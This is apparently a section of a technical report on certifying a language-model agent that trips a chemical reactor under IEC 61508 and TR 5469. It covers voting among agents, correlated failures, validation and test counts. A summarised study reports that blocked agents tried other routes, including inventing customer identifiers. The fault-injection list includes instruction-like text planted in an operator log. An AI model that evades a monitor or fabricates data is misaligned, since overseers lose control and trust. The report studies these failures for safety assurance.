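The last row shows that the benefit disappears if the agent depends on the same transmitters as the fixed rule. If the transmitters fail, both the rule and the agent fail, so the agent is a backup only for the controller, which hardly ever fails. Even a perfect agent could not bring the total below 0.004, because it uses the same valves.

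### Three agents and a vote

An owner who wants the agent to decide the trip might install three agents and trip the reactor when at least two of them call for it. The vote fails if two or more agents fail. If each fails on 2% of demands and their failures are independent, the probability is:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

This is well below the 0.0039 available, and the total for the function is 0.0073.

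The calculation depends on independence, which a common cause failure violates. The three agents might read the same misleading log entry, run on the same overloaded server or have learned the same mistaken idea about standby pumps. Engineers often describe such failures with the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the components at once. For a vote that needs two of three agents, each with failure probability q:

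probability that the vote fails ≈ β × q + 3 × ((1 − β) × q)²

If 30% of the agents' failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.006 and the second is about 0.0006. The vote then fails on about 0.0066 of demands, more than five times the figure for independent failures, and the function's total is 0.0127, which meets only SIL 1. The vote stays within the 0.0039 available only if β is at most about 15%.

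The shared cause is a separate basic event in the fault tree and forms a minimal cut set with one member, whereas the independent failures form cut sets of two. Adding more agents reduces the contribution from independent failures but not the 0.006 from the shared cause. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives the same kind of lower limit for majority votes among language model agents. In its example, each agent fails 5.5% of the time and the failures have a correlation of 0.12, so the vote's failure rate cannot fall below about 0.7%, however many agents vote.

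IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating common cause failures, but the title of Part 6, Annex D, restricts it to "hardware-related" ones. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapt the method to software in digital control systems. They look for a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that lets it reach several components. For three agents, the operator log or any messages between them could be such a mechanism. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent typically accepts flawed input from another agent uncritically. If one agent summarised the log for the other two, a mistake in the summary could defeat the vote.

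Agents can fail together even without a shared defect, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in ten occurs during a planned pump switch, and each agent fails on 11% of these demands and 1% of the others, which again averages 2%. Even if the agents err independently within each kind of demand, the vote fails on about 0.36% of all demands, three times the rate calculated from the 2% average.

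### How often language models fail together

Long before language models, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by having separate teams write programs to the same specification. The programs often failed on the same inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) attribute this to shared readings of ambiguous specifications and similar design strategies. They ran a similar test with programs written by twelve language models for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

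In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) study decisions more like the reactor's yes-or-no decision. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which accepted or rejected items in four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code. They assume that a hidden score lies behind each vote and estimate how strongly two models' scores correlate, from 0 for independent models to 1 for identical judgement. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote among three of them brought almost no benefit. Running three copies of the same agent would therefore do little to make the reactor safer. Freely available models from different families still had an average correlation of about 0.6.

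This correlation is not the same as β. For two agents that each fail on 2% of demands, a correlation of 0.6 between the hidden scores means that when one fails, the other also fails in about 23% of cases. A vote that needs two of three such agents fails on about 0.010 of demands, so it only halves the failure probability of a single agent. Li and Hai also give a formula for the limit that a majority vote approaches as the number of agents grows:

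limit = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is the probability that one agent decides correctly, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.98 and ρ = 0.6, the limit is 0.0040, which slightly exceeds the 0.0039 available even with an unlimited number of agents. These results are extrapolated from general benchmarks to a rare failure in a chemical plant, so they indicate the size of the problem and are not a forecast.

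The owner could also change the voting rule so that any single agent can trip the reactor. Only a failure of all three agents would then be dangerous. Under Li and Hai's model with a correlation of 0.6, the probability of this is about 0.002 per demand, which meets the target. However, false trips could become up to three times as frequent. The beta-factor model gives 0.006 for the same rule because it assumes that every shared cause disables all three agents. *Use of the PDS method for railway applications*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, corrects for this with a factor that depends on how many components must work. The number matters because a cause that disables only two of the three agents defeats a two-out-of-three vote but still leaves one agent able to trip the reactor under the new rule.

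Evidence suggests that 0.002 is too optimistic. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the strongest models available in June 2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared failure, but Chen found a similar pattern on programming tasks. If any one agent can trip the reactor, the agents fail to trip it only when all of them fail, and estimates based on correlations between pairs can be too low for that case. Chen also shows that the share of problems a vote gets right cannot exceed the share that at least one member gets right.

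Better models may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. This figure is the rate of agreement when both models are already wrong. How often both are wrong at once matters more for a trip decision, since there is only one way to vote wrongly during a loss of cooling. Still, the link between accuracy and similar errors suggests that a newer agent could have a lower q and a higher β.

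A vote can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one. In contrast, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three programs written by agents cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Voting can help, but an owner cannot assume the factor of 17 that independence would give for the reactor.

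### What TR 5469 says about diversity

TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity to reduce systematic failures. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists several ways to make the channels different:

- different development teams
- different training data and separate rules for labelling it
- different formulations of the problem
- different computer hardware
- different sensors
- different methods of self-checking
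- different kinds of AI technology

An owner who buys language models from three vendors gets different development teams but has no control over the training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that using different vendors is weak evidence of independence because they train on overlapping public texts, sometimes derive their models from the same base, and test them on the same benchmarks. The owner has more control over the sensors and the kind of technology. A small model that receives only coolant flow and temperature cannot misread the operator log, so it would not share that cause of failure with a language model.

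TR 5469 describes independently trained models as unlikely to make errors on the same test cases, but the measurements above contradict this for language models. TR 5469 also allows a safety argument to rely on freedom from common cause failures if verification, validation and simulation show that the redundant networks have none. Simulation can reveal shared failures, and the owner should look for them in the situations where the agents are weakest. But a finite number of runs without a shared failure only limits how frequent such failures can be. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from research on software diversity and model ensembles. It says engineers have to measure how many votes go to the same wrong answer and cannot infer this from the number of different models or providers.

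### Situations, sequences and evidence

A single figure for the agent also hides how its failures depend on the cause of the demand. Suppose power dips cause 20% of cooling failures. The same dips slow down the model server, so the agent fails on 8% of these demands and on 0.5% of the others. The average is 2%, but power dips account for four fifths of the agent's failures. Engineers who enter only the average might spend their time rewriting the prompt, when most of the failures come from the power supply. Building a separate tree for each cause of cooling failure shows them this link. A battery for the server might then bring the average down to about 0.5%, which is close to the 0.39% available.

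Sequences are harder to represent because an ordinary fault tree records whether events occur but not in what order, and it cannot represent an agent that repeats its loop. *Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) outlines dynamic fault trees, which add gates for this purpose. One gate responds only if its inputs fail in a certain order. This order matters for the agent's note about the standby pump, which is dangerous if the agent saved it before the pump went for repair. Another represents dependence on a common trigger, such as a network fault that cuts off the log and the pump status together. A third represents spare parts that take over after a failure. An ordinary tree can still include a late answer as one basic event if engineers measure how often the complete loop exceeds its time limit. To calculate that frequency from individual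 rounds, they would need a model in which each tool reply can change how many rounds follow.

Pai's aircraft example shows why a figure in a fault tree is not evidence. In the tree, the sign detector may miss a sign on at most 0.02% of taxi operations. The detector examines 12 images and must recognise the sign in at least six. From these figures, Pai derives a requirement that it miss the sign in no more than 10% of individual images. At that rate, it would overlook a sign on only about 0.005% of taxi operations if the misses were independent. But successive images show nearly the same scene, so they are not. Pai therefore uses the calculation only to set the requirement and insists that engineers verify the detector on realistic image sequences.

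The 0.0039 in the reactor tree is likewise a requirement, and the 0.02 is an assumption. If an engineer enters 0.003 for the agent, the tree gives 0.0091 and the safety function appears to meet SIL 2, whether the agent would fail on one demand in 300 or one in 30. An assessor should ask for the source of the agent's figure before checking the arithmetic.

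## What does validation in proportion to the SIL mean for learned software?

Validation supplies much of the evidence for the agent's figure in the fault tree. For conventional software, IEC 61508 calls for more rigorous development methods at higher SILs. Many of these methods depend on readable program code or a detailed specification, and a learned model has neither. Engineers can partly compensate with tests based on the reactor's hazards, a validated simulator, fault injection and formal checks of what the agent may do. Nobody has shown that these substitutes give the confidence that a SIL 2 function needs.

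### How IEC 61508 grades effort

For each phase of software development, Part 3 has a table that rates techniques at each SIL. CASS (2023), the 61508 Association's guide for software assessors, explains that developers may use other techniques if these meet the spirit of the standard. The assessor then has to check that the alternatives suit the SIL. Any substitute for a method that doesn't work on a learned model has to meet both conditions.

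The table below shows how three demands rise with the SIL. The first two rows follow CASS, and the third gives ratings from LDRA, a supplier of software testing tools.

| Demand | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code that tests must execute | Every entry point | Every statement | Every branch | Every condition (MC/DC) |
| Form of the software requirements | Structured language may be enough | Structured language may be enough | Semi-formal methods highly recommended | Formal methods highly recommended |
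| Probabilistic testing | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

The reactor's fixed rule illustrates the first row. Suppose its program contains one decision, which is to trip if at least two of the three transmitters read high. A single test with two high readings enters the program and executes every statement. Branch coverage needs a second test in which the program does not trip. The strictest kind, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each transmitter can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough: transmitters 1 and 2 high (trip), 2 and 3 high (trip), only 1 high (no trip), and only 2 high (no trip). Parasoft's *Guide to Achieving Functional Safety in Industrial Automation* lists the stricter kinds of coverage as "recommended" at the lower SILs, so the table shows where each becomes "highly recommended".

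In the second row, semi-formal methods use diagrams and tables with a defined meaning, such as state diagrams, and formal methods use mathematical notation. Probabilistic testing runs the software on inputs drawn from the operational profile to estimate how often it fails.

The standard's techniques are meant to give safety software certain properties. Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* lists the 16 properties, including completeness, correctness, predictability, repeatability and the ability to be safely modified. More than 200 requirements in the standard contribute to these properties, which should emerge from the whole process rather than be built in separately. A property can also mean different things in different phases. A complete requirements specification covers every safety need from earlier phases, while a complete set of module tests covers every requirement in the design.

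Developers must also apply each technique with enough rigour. CASS expects level R1 at SIL 1 and 2, R2 at SIL 3, and the highest available level at SIL 4. SIL 1 and SIL 2 therefore call for different techniques but the same minimum rigour. A quick check of the code with a simple free tool is R1. Tests can reach R2 if they have objective targets, such as a stated coverage. A formal proof of correctness is R3. According to IEC, the draft third edition keeps this system but grades the techniques against the required systematic capability.

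### Why the grading fits a learned model badly

TR 5469 gives four main reasons why verification and validation are harder for models that learn from data. Its chapter on this covers class II technology at usage levels A1 to C. The agent that decides whether to trip more plausibly belongs to class III, so the chapter's solutions may not be enough.

The first reason is the lack of a detailed specification. The training data largely take its place, so engineers can't trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement. The reactor agent has a written top-level requirement, a complete trip within two minutes, but no document specifies how it should interpret "pump B sounds rough, will look after lunch".

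A purchased model makes validation harder. For existing software without a sufficient operating record, CASS expects a precise design specification, reviews of all the code, and evidence that unneeded functions cannot interfere with safety. Developers can provide this evidence by removing or disabling those functions. A general language model has many unneeded abilities, such as writing poems and translating contracts, and nobody knows how to remove them all from its weights without affecting the abilities that are needed.

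Engineers also cannot separate a learned model's behaviour by hazard. In conventional software, each identified risk usually has its own countermeasure, which engineers can test by itself. With a learned model, data added to reduce one risk can change how the model handles the others. Changes to a prompt can have the same effect. If the owner adds the sentence "A running standby pump does not prove that water is flowing," it may correct the error with the shut outlet valve, but it may also change how the agent responds to a power dip, so the team has to test both again.

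Code coverage means little for a neural network. The program that runs the network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input, with few or no branches, so a tester could report close to 100% statement coverage after one harmless prompt. Whether the network makes a good or bad decision depends on its weights, which code coverage does not measure.

The last reason is that the outputs seem unpredictable, which makes tests based on the internal structure less effective. A single pass is also weak evidence for an agent that samples its answers. If the agent fails a scenario in one run out of ten, it will pass a single test 90% of the time.

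Engineers could avoid all four problems if they understood the model well enough to treat it as class I. They can map which internal parts of a network contributed to a decision, but this partial explanation is not enough, because other parts that they cannot explain may still invalidate the result.

### Which techniques carry over

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables in Part 3 row by row. The table below condenses the version published by the Bureau of Indian Standards.

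| Result | Examples of techniques | Use for the reactor agent |
|---|---|---|
| Carries over | Functional tests, boundary values, process simulation, response-time tests, configuration management | Tests of the complete agent layer during simulated losses of cooling |
| Works mainly on the surrounding code | Coding standards, restricted programming languages, static analysis, code coverage | Checks of the loop program and the tools |
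| Fails, or covers only small parts | Stateless design, formal proof of the whole system | Little or no use for the model |

These results are optimistic for a language model because the annex covers only class I technology. "Applicable" also means only that engineers can carry out the technique, and the result may be weaker evidence than it is for conventional software. For example, the annex rates equivalence classes as applicable. Testers divide the inputs into groups that the software should treat alike and test a few members of each. For the fixed rule, 112 °C and 113 °C are in the same group because the program compares both with 110 °C. The agent, as explained earlier, may treat even nearly identical temperatures differently.

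The annex calls stateless design inappropriate for AI but gives no reason. Clearing the agent's memory after every episode, as suggested earlier, would come close to a stateless design.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) sorted the software techniques in the car industry's functional safety standard in a similar way. A significant part of the standard applied to machine learning, but most of the "highly recommended" techniques that applied were for the lower integrity levels. If the same holds for IEC 61508, the gap between what the standard calls for and what engineers can do widens as the SIL rises.

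### From hazards to test data

When a model has no detailed specification, testers can use the hazard analysis to structure their tests. TR 5469 gives four criteria for the data, which apply to the reactor as follows.

1. Every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis has corresponding data. Suppose the analysis lists six causes of cooling failure: a stopped pump, a power dip, a blocked filter, a shut valve, a leak and a failed cooling tower. Each needs at least one test.
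2. The data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that lead to each risk. A pump can stop in summer or winter, on the day or night shift, with all transmitters working or one offline, and while the server is idle or busy. The operator log can be helpful, silent or misleading.
3. For each situation, the data are numerous and varied enough to cover the possible states of the system. One misleading log entry is too few, because operators can mislead the agent in many ways.
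4. The results are stable when the input changes in ways that people would consider unimportant. The agent should make the same decision if "standby pump due on at 22:00" becomes "will swap pumps at ten tonight".

The variations in this example produce 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 288 combinations. TR 5469 suggests combinatorial testing, an established way to reduce the number of tests. Eighteen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, such as a power dip with a misleading log. However, they will not include every combination of three values, so they could miss an error that occurs only when a power dip, a misleading log and a busy server coincide.

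An owner who buys a finished model can apply these criteria only to the test data, since the supplier chose the training data. The training and test data also have to be independent, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen and fail on new ones. The same problem arises if prompt writers adjust the wording until the agent passes 18 known scenarios, because its results on those scenarios no longer show how it handles unfamiliar ones. One precaution is for a different team to write the final tests and keep them secret from the prompt writers.

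Each test also needs a test oracle, the source of information engineers use to decide whether the agent passed. For a loss of cooling, the oracle can be a simple requirement that both valves reach the correct position within two minutes. A case in which the standby pump may start in time is harder to judge, so engineers could simulate it with and without a trip to see whether the trip was needed. TR 5469 also describes back-to-back testing, in which engineers compare two versions of a system. The reactor's existing fixed rule would be a useful comparison because the team can investigate every case in which the rule trips and the agent doesn't. A second agent trained on the same data would be a poor choice because it may have the same gaps.

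A poorly chosen metric can hide dangerous errors. Suppose a test set contains 900 normal situations and 100 losses of cooling. An agent that misses five losses of cooling and makes no other errors has an accuracy of 99.5%, yet it fails on 5% of demands, five times the SIL 2 limit. The team should therefore report missed trips separately. TR 5469 also recommends testing rare but severe events more often than they occur. This is sensible, but the share of failed tests then no longer equals the probability of failure on demand.

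### Testing on a simulated reactor

Engineers can't cut off cooling to a reactor full of reactants thousands of times, so most tests have to be simulated. In TR 5469's terms, they can give prompts directly to the model (model in the loop), run the complete agent layer against a simulated plant (software in the loop), or connect the real server and safety controller to simulated signals (hardware in the loop). Software in the loop is usually abbreviated SIL, but here SIL means safety integrity level. Running the same scenarios at all three levels reduces the number of physical tests needed.

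A simulator can be wrong too. Suppose the simulated contents heat up 20% too slowly. In the simulator, the quench can then stop the runaway if it starts within about 150 seconds, whereas the real limit is 120 seconds. An agent that acts at 140 seconds passes every simulated test, but the real vessel may burst.

TR 5469 lists four attributes that the team should assess before relying on a simulator:

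- Fitness for purpose: the simulator includes what matters for the test. A reactor simulator that represents only the pump's motor, and not the flow of water, could never reproduce the accident with the shut outlet valve.
- Capability: the tests can reveal faults. The team might delete the trip instruction from the prompt and check that the tests detect the change.
- Correctness: the simulator solves its equations properly and does not behave unrealistically for inputs outside the validation cases.
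- Accuracy: its results match reality. Engineers could compare simulated temperatures with records of past cooling failures and with trials in which the vessel contains hot water.

The simulator would be a class T2 tool under CASS, meaning that it can leave a defect undetected but cannot create one in the running software. CASS calls for documentation that clearly defines how such a tool behaves and an assessment of the project's reliance on it, which would be heavy for the reactor agent.

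The operator log is probably the hardest part to simulate, because equations can model a rise in temperature but not what a tired technician writes at night. A language model could generate thousands of entries, but they might be clearer and more uniform than real ones. Entries from the plant's own archive are safer test material, even if there are fewer of them.

Physical tests are still useful because they can reveal unexpected delays and interactions. TR 5469 gives the example of repeating the final on-site test of a safety stopping function until a statistical analysis shows that the relevant values stay within their limits. At the reactor, staff could fill the vessel with water, stop the cooling pump and measure when each valve reaches its position.

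### Injecting faults and changing inputs

In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce faults and observe the response. A simulator lets them do this at many points and in combinations that would be impractical on the real plant. For the agent, the team could inject faults such as these:

- Sensors: a transmitter stays at 80 °C, drifts slowly or goes offline.
- Tools: the pump status arrives late, is an hour old or belongs to another pump.
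- Server: a second program slows down the model, or the server restarts during a demand.
- Text: the log contains a sentence that looks like an instruction.

If the team lists ten faults, it has ten single faults and 45 pairs to test for each cause of cooling failure. As in the other tests, whether the agent passes should depend only on the valve positions and times.

Engineers can also alter individual weights to simulate hardware faults. TR 5469 cites research that found deep neural networks fairly insensitive to brief memory errors. That result applies only to random hardware disturbances, not to the other faults on the list.

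Robustness tests start from a case that the agent handles correctly and make small changes to it. For numerical inputs, researchers sometimes calculate a safe radius, which is how far an input can change without affecting the output, but TR 5469 describes this as an emerging discipline. The idea is hard to apply to text. Inserting "not" into "the pump is running" is a small change that reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve the meaning. The team therefore needs people, or at least a carefully checked program, to decide which log entries are equivalent.

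### Formal checks of the permitted actions

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case covered by a model of the system. Annex A of TR 5469 describes this as hardly possible for a whole AI system. The program around the reactor agent is much easier to verify if it allows only a few commands.

In such a check, engineers assume that the language model may request anything at any time. If the loop program accepts six kinds of request, each with three possible replies, and stops after five rounds, there are about two million sequences. A model checker, a program that searches such sequences automatically, can examine all of them. One property it could check is that the agent never ends a trip:

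G(trip → G ¬close_quench)

G means "from now on", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The formula requires that the program never executes a command to close the quench valve after any trip command. Engineers could also check that the feed and quench commands always occur together and that no command reaches the neighbouring reactor.

These results hold however badly the language model behaves, because the check makes no assumption about its answers. Their main limitation has the same cause. The model could answer "wait" every time, so no proof can show that the agent will trip the reactor when the cooling fails. A separate timer could guarantee the trip, but the proof would then be about the timer. Formal checks can therefore rule out forbidden commands but not a missing trip command, which is this agent's most important failure.

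### What 38 studies of agents found

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents based on language models. The review is based on a search of six databases in May 2026 and rates the strength of the evidence for nine main claims.

They consider specification the bottleneck. In one benchmark, GPT-4o, a fairly old model, translated ordinary language into a formal planning language. Its output followed the rules of the language in 96.1% of cases but had the correct meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. A checker that uses a wrong formula can approve an unsafe plan. This problem is smaller for the reactor, because engineers can write and review a few formulas by hand.

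A workflow can be verified before an agent acts if it is finite and fixed in advance. One tool checked graphs of up to 5,000 steps in less than a second. It found that 27% of 18 workflows had structural defects and 55% violated a rule that a person must approve certain actions. Such tools can't check a plan that the agent makes up as it goes along. Systems that verified complete plans handled only about 5 to 30 actions. An agent that may only query a few instruments and trip the reactor would fit within this limit, but one that invents its own recovery procedures might not.

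Dantas and colleagues regard monitoring during operation as the most mature approach. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, but most monitors check only the next action or a short sequence of actions. Only one of the six monitoring systems they compared had a delay reported in milliseconds, and no study measured the effect on the total time for a task. The reactor's owner would have to measure this because of the two-minute limit.

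Blocking unsafe actions does not necessarily produce a safe result. In a study of agents that carried out customer transactions, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, the agents tried other routes, such as inventing customer identifiers. Another system replaced each forbidden tool call with a permitted one. With GPT-5, rule compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and the task performance score from 66.1% to 70.6%.

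The comparison suggests that a blocked action needs a safe alternative. For the reactor, the surrounding program can provide one by tripping the reactor whenever it refuses a command. If the agent then abandoned its task, the plant would lose the batch but no one would be in danger. Dantas and colleagues suspect that agents behave worse after a refusal because such situations were rare in their training. They have not tested this, but it is a good reason to include refused commands in the reactor's fault injection tests.

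The evidence in the review is thin. Seven of the nine claims received the lowest rating, "very low", meaning further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. The customer transaction study used two small models, and nobody has repeated it. One person selected the studies for the review, and a later check found ten earlier papers that the original search missed. None of the approaches in the review combined a reliable guarantee with complete coverage, realistic scale, correct meaning and a useful agent.

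### An illustrative plan for the reactor agent

The illustrative plan below shows how requirements for the agent could increase with the SIL. All its figures are assumptions. The SIL 2 column applies to the reactor, and the other columns show what might apply if the hazard analysis had assigned a different target.

| Activity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Numbered sentences | Numbered sentences, each linked to a hazard and a test | State diagrams and decision tables, with the same links |
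| Code coverage of the loop program | Entry points | Statements | Branches |
| Scenarios | 6, one per cause of cooling failure | 18, covering every pair of values | 36, covering every set of three values |
| Versions of each scenario with different wording and readings | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Fault injection for each cause | 10 single faults | 45 pairs | 45 pairs, at three different moments |
| Repetitions of each simulated test | 3 | 10 | 30 |
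| Evidence for the simulator | Comparison with plant records | Also trials with hot water | Also a second simulator by another team |
| Formal checks | Review of permitted commands | All command sequences | Also a proof that the loop program matches the checked model |
| Physical trips on site | 3 | 10 | 30 |

The plan requires 270 simulated runs at SIL 1, 6,300 at SIL 2 and 132,300 at SIL 3. The simulator cannot speed up time, because the agent's response time is part of the test. If each run takes two minutes, one test system needs about nine hours for SIL 1, nine days for SIL 2 and six months for SIL 3. Running several systems in parallel could shorten this, if they behave like the one on site.

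These runs check that the agent handles a planned range of situations. The number of runs is not derived from a failure target, and the next section covers how many failure-free tests a numerical claim needs. A single missed trip during the runs should stop the validation until the team has found and corrected the cause.

Completing the SIL 2 column would not by itself give the agent a systematic capability of SC 2. No standard recognises this set of methods as sufficient for a class III technology, so an assessor would have to accept an argument that each substitute provides the same property as the technique it replaces. That argument is fairly strong for the loop program and weakest for the model's decisions, where it depends almost entirely on the choice of scenarios and the realism of the simulator.

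### Is more testing the same as more rigour?

There is a good case that validation in proportion to the SIL means more testing at higher SILs. CASS makes testing the main method of validating software and treats modelling as a supplement. The standard itself expects more thorough testing at higher SILs, as its code coverage requirements show. For a model that nobody can review line by line, observed behaviour is the most direct evidence. Tests of an agent also cost less than trials of physical equipment, so an owner can run far more of them than the designers of relay systems could. Following TR 5469, the team can derive the number of tests from the target failure rate and the desired statistical confidence, which links the amount of testing to the SIL.

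The opposing answer is that rigour concerns the quality and variety of the evidence. According to a report published by ONR, the British nuclear regulator, it is widely accepted that a software safety assessment cannot be limited to verifying and testing the finished product. Several of the 16 properties, such as the ability to be safely modified, are hard to demonstrate by running the software. More runs also repeat any mistake in the test design. If the hazard analysis omits a seventh cause of cooling failure, 132,300 runs with the other six will not reveal it, and if the simulator heats up too slowly, every run will give the same false reassurance. CASS calls for probabilistic testing at SIL 4, the highest level, but notes that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way in practice.

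The second answer is more convincing for the reactor, although large numbers of tests are still necessary. More runs reduce the statistical uncertainty about situations that the team has described correctly. Only other work, such as a better hazard analysis, trials with hot water or a second simulator, can show whether the description is correct. An owner with a limited budget should therefore check the scenarios and the simulator before paying for another 100,000 runs.

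*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) proposes replacing the fixed link between a SIL and a list of measures with an assurance case, a structured argument that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient. This suits an agent better than a table written for program code, because the owner must explain why, for instance, 20 versions of a log entry are enough. But it also gives the owner more freedom to argue that whatever evidence is available is sufficient, so the result depends heavily on an assessor who is able and willing to reject a weak argument.

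## Can a non-deterministic controller meet the numerical failure targets?

A controller that sometimes responds differently to the same situation can still meet a numerical target if it fails rarely enough. At 95% confidence, 767 representative tests without a dangerous failure would support the figure the reactor agent needs, and a simulator could run them in little more than a day. Showing that the tests represent real demands is harder, because the reactor loses its cooling only about once in ten years. For a function that works continuously, demonstrating even SIL 2 by testing would take centuries.

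### Claiming the target without measuring the software

IEC 61508 lets engineers claim that a safety function meets its numerical target without quantifying systematic failures, provided they have met all the standard's requirements. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 keeps this rule. For the reactor's fixed trip rule, engineers would calculate 0.0061 from the hardware, develop the software by the methods for SIL 2, and claim 0.0061 for the whole function without measuring how often the software fails.

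A SIL sets a reliability target for the safety function, and the software has to meet a share of it. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the standard never requires developers to demonstrate that the software meets its share. They know of very few cases in which developers have done so to an assessor's satisfaction, and they think it should be routine.

The rule has some support from experience with conventional software. According to the draft, the requirements are based on industrial experience and judgement, so there is a record of programs built this way that seldom failed. The agent has no such record. Its owner also cannot meet the rule's condition, because several of the techniques in Part 3 do not work on a learned model.

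Applying only the requirements that fit would leave out those meant to find design faults in the model, the part that decides whether to trip. Even if the loop program had full statement coverage and its documents were in order, there would be no basis for treating the model's wrong decisions as negligible. The agent's failure figure would therefore have to come from measurement.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 similarly has teams derive an acceptable failure rate from the target for the whole system, and justify it, where absolute proof is impossible. It says that tests cannot give a hard upper limit on the error rate, but can give a statistical confidence interval for a stated distribution of inputs. It mentions such statistics as part of the justification for class III, although its classification table lists no sufficient methods for that class. An owner could therefore use test statistics as evidence,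 but could not present them as a recognised route to approval.

### How many failure-free demands are enough?

Suppose the agent fails dangerously on a share p of demands, and each test is an independent trial. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails on 1% of demands would pass 100 tests in a row 37% of the time, so 100 clean tests are weak evidence against such an agent. It would pass 299 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. Engineers then say that 299 clean tests show a failure probability below 1% with 95% confidence. For a confidence level C, the number of tests follows from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C:

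n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. The table rounds each result up to a whole test.

| Failure probability to rule out | Relevance | Clean tests at 95% | Clean tests at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Upper limit of SIL 1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | Upper limit of SIL 2 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.0039 | Share left for the reactor agent | 767 | 1,179 |
| 0.001 | Upper limit of SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
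| 0.0001 | Upper limit of SIL 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At two minutes per run, 767 tests take about 26 hours on one test system. The 6,300 runs of the illustrative SIL 2 plan in the previous section take nine days, but the two sets of tests serve different purposes.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. If its true failure probability is 0.001, almost four times better than necessary, it has only a 46% chance of completing 767 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need to fail on no more than about one demand in 7,300. The team could allow one failure by running 1,215 tests, but only if it decides to do so before testing begins. If it corrects the agent after a failure, the corrected agent is a new version and the count restarts from zero.

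For functions in high-demand or continuous mode, engineers count hours instead of demands. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ. SIL 2 in this mode requires a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours, so a failure-free test would take about 3 million hours, or 342 years. An owner could run 342 identical systems for a year each, but would have to supply all of them with realistic inputs throughout. An agent that continuously controlled the cooling as a safety function would need this much testing, but the agent that only trips the reactor does not.

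These formulas are the same whether or not the controller is deterministic. Engineers would need the same 767 tests to demonstrate a failure probability of 0.0039 for the fixed trip rule by testing alone. Non-determinism only makes a single pass weaker evidence that the controller would respond correctly if the same situation occurred again.

The tested figure stays constant over the product's life. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that PFDavg, by contrast, mainly measures how often hardware is unavailable, given its tests and repairs. Engineers can still add the two in the reactor's fault tree, because each gives the chance that a part will fail when a demand comes. But testing the valves twice as often would lower only the valves' contribution to the total, not the tested figure.

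### Why Annex D asks for ten times as many

Annex D of Part 7 of the standard has its own version of this calculation. The first edition, from 2000, gives 300, 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 failure-free demands for SIL 1 to SIL 4 at 95% confidence. These numbers are about ten times those in the table above because Annex D uses the strict end of each SIL's range, while Ladkin and Littlewood use the lenient end. For example, SIL 2 runs from 0.001 to just below 0.01, and the number of tests in Annex D is enough to rule out anything above 0.001.

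The smallest number of tests in the range is enough to claim a probability of failure below 0.01, which is all SIL 2 requires. An assessor who follows Annex D could ask for 3,000 tests without a failure, so the owner should agree on the number with the assessor before the first run. In simulation, the extra tests would take about three days of computing.

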